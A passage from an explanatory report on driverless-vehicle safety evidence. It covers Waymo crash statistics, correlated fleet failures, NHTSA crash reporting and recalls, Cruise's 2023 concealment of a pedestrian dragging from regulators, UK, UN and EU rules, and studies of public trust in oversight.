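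Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to get hurt. Jang estimated that, across the industry, empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human crashes. Someone was injured in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had people in it. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which they open are down by about as much as crashes with injuries. That is a good answer, but it concerns how often severe crashes happen, while Jang's figure concerns how often people are injured in them.

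The largest gap in the record is freeways. Waymo's published comparison covers only ordinary streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles. The cars that entered closed lanes in 2026 did so mainly on freeways, so the 82% figure cannot be used to argue against California's ban. The comparison also includes no city with much snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped.

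### Deaths are still too few to compare

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national death rate partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about one fatal crash over their 50 million miles. They were in none, but human drivers would also have had a one in three chance of having none over that distance.

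At the same rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo could show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower only if its cars had been in no more than one. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the crash counts, as it would for a human driver waiting in the same row. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not driven far enough. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths and is the nearest available substitute.

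### Trucks, trains and warehouse robots

Driverless trucks have only a short safety record so far. Aurora's half a million or so driverless miles, even without a serious crash, would show only that such crashes probably happen less than six times per million miles. Large trucks with human drivers are in somewhat fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so Aurora would need at least 150 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is probably lower. A fleet of 200 trucks, each covering 200,000 miles a year, would take almost four years to drive that far. Miles driven with an observer on board are weaker evidence, because the observer may have prevented a crash.

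Automated metros have carried passengers since the 1980s, so their record is much longer, but it is hard to separate the effect of automation from that of the line's physical design. When Paris replaced the drivers on Line 1 of its metro, it also put doors along the platform edges, which keep people from falling in front of a train. Passengers may well be safer there, but a before-and-after count of accidents would combine the effect of the doors with that of the software.

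*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, compared injuries in Amazon warehouses with and without robots. The robotic warehouses had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. Robots that bring shelves to workers spare them long walks, but they also let managers set a faster pace, and repeating the same movement all day causes strains. The injury rate is therefore a poor measure of how often the robots themselves make mistakes.

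### How a good average can include alarming errors

Suppose human drivers would have 100 crashes on certain streets. A driverless fleet prevents 95 of them but adds 5 that no attentive person would have had, such as driving into floodwater. The fleet has 10 crashes in total, a 90% reduction, but the 5 that look absurd are the ones that make the news.

Driverless cars seem to have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes, as did crashes in which one car turns across another's path. The second finding is less certain because it depends more on how a language model sorted the crash reports.

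Crash rates measure harm that has already happened, so they leave out many of the most alarming errors, which by luck have not yet caused a crash. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in Waymo's November recall caused a collision, though a road worker a few metres further along might have died. These incidents would add nothing to any row of the company's table, even if it covered freeways.

### When a whole fleet shares one fault

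An average also does not show whether failures happen one at a time or all together. Suppose each of a company's 1,000 vehicles has a 0.001 chance of stalling in the road on any given day. The expected number of stalls is 1,000 × 0.001, or one a day.

Suppose each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 stalls on average once in 1,000 days. If the stalls are independent, like flat tyres, none, one or two vehicles stall on most days, and ten or more stall on the same day about once in 9 million days, or 25,000 years. If every stall has the same cause, such as an expired digital certificate in the shared software, all 1,000 vehicles stall together on one day in 1,000 and none stall on the other 999.

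| | Independent stalls | One shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no stalls | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with ten or more | 1 in about 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Most likely number on a bad day | 3 or 4 | 1,000 |

One tow truck could deal with the independent stalls, but a thousand vehicles stalling at once would block junctions across a city and could hold up every ambulance in it, as Waymo's cars threatened to do on a smaller scale in the San Francisco power cut. Even if only a tenth of each vehicle's risk comes from the common cause, the fleet still averages one stall a day, but all of it stops at once about every 27 years.

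The fleet with the shared fault would also look better for a long time. The other fleet would have about 730 stalls in two years, while this one has a 48% chance of having none. Its owner could then cite 730,000 vehicle-days without a failure, but because all the vehicles fail together, these amount to only 730 separate tests. By the formula for miles, the owner would need about 3,000 days without a stall, more than eight years, to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in 1,000 a day. Similarly, a million miles driven by 1,000 identical cars in one dry month is little evidence of how they will perform in a flood.

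Waymo's cars had driven well over 200 million miles when floods exposed such a fault in the spring of 2026. The company suspended rides in Dallas and five other cities after videos showed two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

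## Incident reports, recalls and permission to operate

Bystanders filmed Waymo's cars in floodwater, and cameras on Austin's school buses recorded them passing the buses. Regulators can't depend on someone having a camera, so they require companies to report crashes. Regulators can also make a company correct its software or stop operating. In the United States, the federal government handles crash reports and recalls, while states decide whether driverless cars may carry passengers on their roads.

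### What American companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers named companies that make or operate vehicles with driver assistance or driverless technology. They must report a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. They must report within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For driverless vehicles, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed towing, and companies must report many minor crashes monthly.

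The table applies these rules to some invented cases.

| Event | Report to NHTSA |
| --- | --- |
| A robotaxi knocks over a cyclist, who is bruised | Within five days |
| A robotaxi scrapes a parked car, causing $300 of damage | Monthly |
| Another car bumps a stationary robotaxi, causing $300 of damage | None |
| A car using driver assistance hits a barrier and needs towing, but no airbag opens and nobody is hurt | None |
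| A robotaxi drives past road workers in a closed lane and hits nothing | None |
| A driverless forklift hits a worker in a warehouse | None |

The fifth case matters most for careless errors. The closed-lane incidents behind Waymo's November recall caused no collisions, so the order did not require Waymo to report them. NHTSA can still learn of such errors from complaints and news reports, and a company that finds a safety defect must report it.

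Some people asked NHTSA to collect reports of near misses as well. It declined in May 2026 because this would add to companies' work, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The agency estimates that the current reports already take 19,208 hours a year. A rule covering every near miss would be hard to apply, since companies would have to decide which of thousands of sudden stops counted. But NHTSA could require reports of a few specific errors, such as entering a closed lane or passing a stopped school bus. It plans to turn the order, which otherwise expires in 2028, into a permanent regulation, and could consider adding this requirement then.

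The public sees less than NHTSA does because companies may ask the agency to keep confidential the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the written description of the crash. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that this can hide critical details. Without the description, an outsider may know that a car hit a cyclist at a junction but not that the car had run a red light.

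In 2024 Donald Trump's transition team recommended repealing NHTSA's crash-reporting order because it required "excessive" data collection, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. NHTSA reduced the requirements in 2025 but kept the order.

### How an investigation becomes a recall

When reports suggest a defect, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the company for data. It can then begin a more detailed engineering analysis and, if necessary, order a recall, though companies usually start one themselves before that happens. A software recall rarely requires a garage visit, because the company can send the fix over a mobile network. The recall still puts the defect and the promised remedy on public record, so others can check whether the remedy worked.

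NHTSA checks this through a recall query, like the one on Waymo and school buses. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wanted to find out what caused the incidents that occurred after the update.

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve ordinary cars before they go on sale. No federal standard yet covers how well driverless software drives. State permits fill part of this gap, but their requirements vary. In California, a company needs permission from both the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers.

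A permit also lets a regulator act before a company has a permanent fix, as the DMV did when it banned Waymo's cars from freeways.

### What aviation does differently

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

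The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. NASA runs it so that people don't have to report their mistakes to the FAA, which can punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally does not penalize them. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

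Aviation also separates the search for causes from punishment. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, but it cannot fine anyone and does not decide who is legally liable. It investigates only selected road crashes, such as the one in Tempe. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who would likewise investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles without assigning blame.

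In a confidential reporting system for driverless vehicles, remote assistants and engineers could describe near misses, because there is no driver to do so. The cars' recordings would add details that pilots often forget in their reports. Competitors could then learn about a confusing type of road closure before their own cars encountered it. The main objection is that confidentiality would hide a company's poor safety record from its passengers. Aviation avoids much of this problem by publishing accident reports and keeping near-miss reports anonymous, and road regulators could do the same.

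### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman entered a crosswalk in central San Francisco against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit the woman, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She was seriously injured.

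According to Cruise, the engineering firm Exponent found that the car had tracked the woman correctly before she was thrown into its path. But the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so instead of making an emergency stop, the car pulled over, which is a routine and normally safe action. An error in its map also kept it from detecting that it was already in the outermost lane.

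Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders became fixated on correcting this. They showed journalists a video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise director told colleagues that the car had moved with her underneath. More than 100 employees had this information before the company began briefing officials that day, including some who took part in the briefings, but the company never corrected its public statement.

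Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
| --- | --- |
| NHTSA | The video had connection problems, and the presenter paused it at the impact and did not resume. Cruise sent the full video that afternoon. |
| California DMV | Most Cruise participants recalled showing the full video, with interruptions. DMV officials recalled a video that ended when the car first stopped. |
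| CPUC | An employee telephoned and did not mention the dragging. He recalled offering to show the video, but the CPUC's analyst did not. |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video played properly. |
| Journalists | The video ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. |

The city officials noticed the second movement and asked to see the video again. One asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. In the other meetings, nobody from Cruise described the dragging. Several employees later told investigators they had heard that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed it.

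Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, although the standing order required details of what happened after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the first report, and a week later he filed the second, reporting no updates. Cruise included the dragging only in its third report, on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying on 24 October that the car's behaviour was dangerous and that the company had failed to disclose it. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to Newsday. Its chief executive resigned, and nine other people left in December over the company's response.

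The later penalties were for what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, which also required the company to report regularly on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. The CPUC fined it $112,500. In November 2024 Cruise accepted a criminal fine of $500,000 and admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise met its obligations for three years.

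This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The law firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out for Stanford CIS that the firm's report also contained nothing about GM's internal discussions. The admission does not directly contradict the firm's conclusion, which was mostly about the meetings, because the criminal charge concerned a written report. The admission is still the stronger evidence, because Cruise made it against its own interest.

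GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding (Fortune, 2024). The suspension probably contributed to the decision, since Cruise lost a year in which Waymo kept growing, but nobody can say whether GM would have continued if the suspension hadn't happened.

Cruise clearly lost its regulators' trust by concealing the dragging. A highway patrol official told the company that his colleagues felt they had been "punked", and DMV officials said Cruise had misled them. The DMV might have suspended the permits for the dragging alone, so honesty might not have saved the service. But while an engineer can correct a collision classifier within weeks, a regulator that has been misled also has to doubt everything else the company reports, including its claim that the correction works. The effect on the public is less clear, as AAA's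 next survey found no rise in fear.

### "Careful and competent" drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher safety standard than that of the average driver. Ministers must issue safety principles intended to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase comes from the law on careless driving, which judges motorists against what a competent and careful driver would do. This standard excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who raise the average crash rate.

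One way to test an automated vehicle is to compare it with a mathematical model of a good driver. UN Regulation 157, on automated motorway driving, already includes one. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration then builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 m/s².

If the other car is travelling 10 m/s (22 mph) slower, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver brakes, by 5.5 metres while braking builds up and by another 3.9 metres before the speeds match. The model driver can therefore avoid a crash if the gap starts at 21 metres or more, so the automated car must too. If the gap starts at 15 metres, even a good driver would crash, so the test would not count the crash against the automated car.

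Waymo's researchers used a similar model in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon and colleagues, 2022). They simulated real fatal crashes, replacing one of the people involved with a driver who was always sober and attentive. This model driver prevented about 63% of the crashes, and Waymo's software prevented 75%. Waymo chose the model and ran the simulations itself, so a regulator would want to repeat them.

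These tests measure reaction time, but many careless errors have nothing to do with it. A careful driver who had just hit someone would get out and look before moving the car, so Cruise's car failed the standard even if the collision was unavoidable. To test for this kind of error, regulators could ask driving examiners to judge recordings of difficult situations without telling them whether a person or a computer was driving.

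The standard is also unclear about a vehicle that rarely crashes but sometimes does something no careful driver would do. The Act partly resolves this by requiring the vehicle to have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, so a car that kept entering closed lanes could fail even if it rarely injured anyone. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold important safety information from the regulator or give it false information, which is close to what Cruise did.

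The British government planned to allow small pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

### International and American rules

A UN working party approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote on it in June. It could take effect in early 2027 on that timetable. Regulation 157 covers only motorway driving with a person in the driver's seat, while the new rules would also cover vehicles without a driver. Companies would need a safety case, an audited safety management system, and a way to monitor and report problems after release.

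The United States is at an earlier stage. NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless vehicles, with tests to measure them, before Trump's term ends, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that the agency is paying for a three-year, $5 million project to gather the data.

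NHTSA is removing rules that assume a human driver. It has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles without manual controls, though they would still have to stop within the same distance. In October it proposed similar changes for lights, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). These changes make driverless vehicles easier to sell without adding any test of how well they drive. In June the agency also withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

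One recent decision comes closer to a federal permit. In July NHTSA allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, although they do not meet all the usual standards. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) notes that this permission is subject to an oversight structure. The conditions let NHTSA expand what the cars may do as the technology improves. Zoox still needs state permits.

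The Department of Transportation has asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws, and for mandatory safety management systems, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). A single national standard would spare companies from meeting different rules in every state. But if Congress overrides state permits before NHTSA has a tested standard, regulators will lose the power that California used against Cruise and Waymo.

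### The EU's AI Act and the uses no law covers

The EU's AI Act sets several requirements, including human oversight, for high-risk systems such as safety components in road traffic management, utilities and critical digital infrastructure. These requirements were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

Providers will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, document how it works, make it record events automatically, and show that it is accurate and robust enough. Organisations that use the system must monitor it and keep its records for at least six months. If the system causes a serious incident, the provider must normally tell the authorities within 15 days, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. But providers of infrastructure systems generally assess their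 own compliance, so no outside body has to approve the system first.

Most logistics software falls outside all these rules. An agent that books trucks, orders stock or plans delivery routes is neither a vehicle nor a safety component of road traffic management. A driverless forklift must comply with machinery and workplace safety law, but NHTSA's order does not apply inside a warehouse. The AI Act does cover software that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, but it does so to protect their rights at work.

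Other laws still apply to the results of an AI agent's decisions. A company that lets vaccines get too warm breaks the rules on distributing medicines, whether a clerk or an agent booked the truck. Those rules make the company responsible for the shipment, but they do not require anyone to test the agent beforehand or to tell other companies using the same software about the mistake.

### Does oversight reassure people?

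People say they want more oversight. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The questions were about AI in general and followed news about rogue AI agents, so the answers are weak evidence of views on vehicles and freight. But in a Consumer Reports survey in January, 89% wanted self-driving car companies to be required to report collisions and other dangerous incidents.

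People can support a rule without expecting it to make them feel safer. In the Advocates poll, 61% said minimum government requirements would ease their concern, according to yanni-india.in (2026). These respondents were predicting how they would feel, and people often get such predictions wrong.

Experiments on certification have had mixed results. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues found that people reported more trust in AI systems, and more willingness to use them, when the systems had a label from an independent audit. But in *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally did not increase trust, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued them. If the second finding applies to vehicles, a company's own safety seal would do little to increase trust among the 74% who distrust AI companies'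 leaders, and a government seal would increase it only among people who trust the government.

A car's explanations of its automated actions can increase trust without making people calmer. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du and colleagues, 2019), 32 people rode in a simulated self-driving car. They trusted it more when it explained its actions beforehand than afterwards, but they were no less anxious. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (Koo and colleagues, 2015), people drove a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. They liked it best when it gave only the reason for braking, such as an obstacle ahead. They drove most safely when it also described what it was doing, but the extra information made them more anxious.

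*Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) tested ways to repair trust after a robot working with participants made several mistakes. The robot apologised, explained, promised to improve or denied responsibility. None of these fully restored trust, and denial worked worst. This fits what happened between Cruise and its regulators, although a robot's scripted reply is very different from a company withholding facts about an injury.

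All of these experiments measured reactions to labels or messages, usually within a single session. None tested whether real oversight, such as a recall or a suspended permit, makes people less afraid. News of a recall could reassure people that someone is checking, or it could mainly make them aware of an error. Researchers could test this by giving one group a report of the error, a second group the same report with an account of the regulator's response, and a third group neither. They could then ask everyone how afraid they are, immediately and again a few months later.
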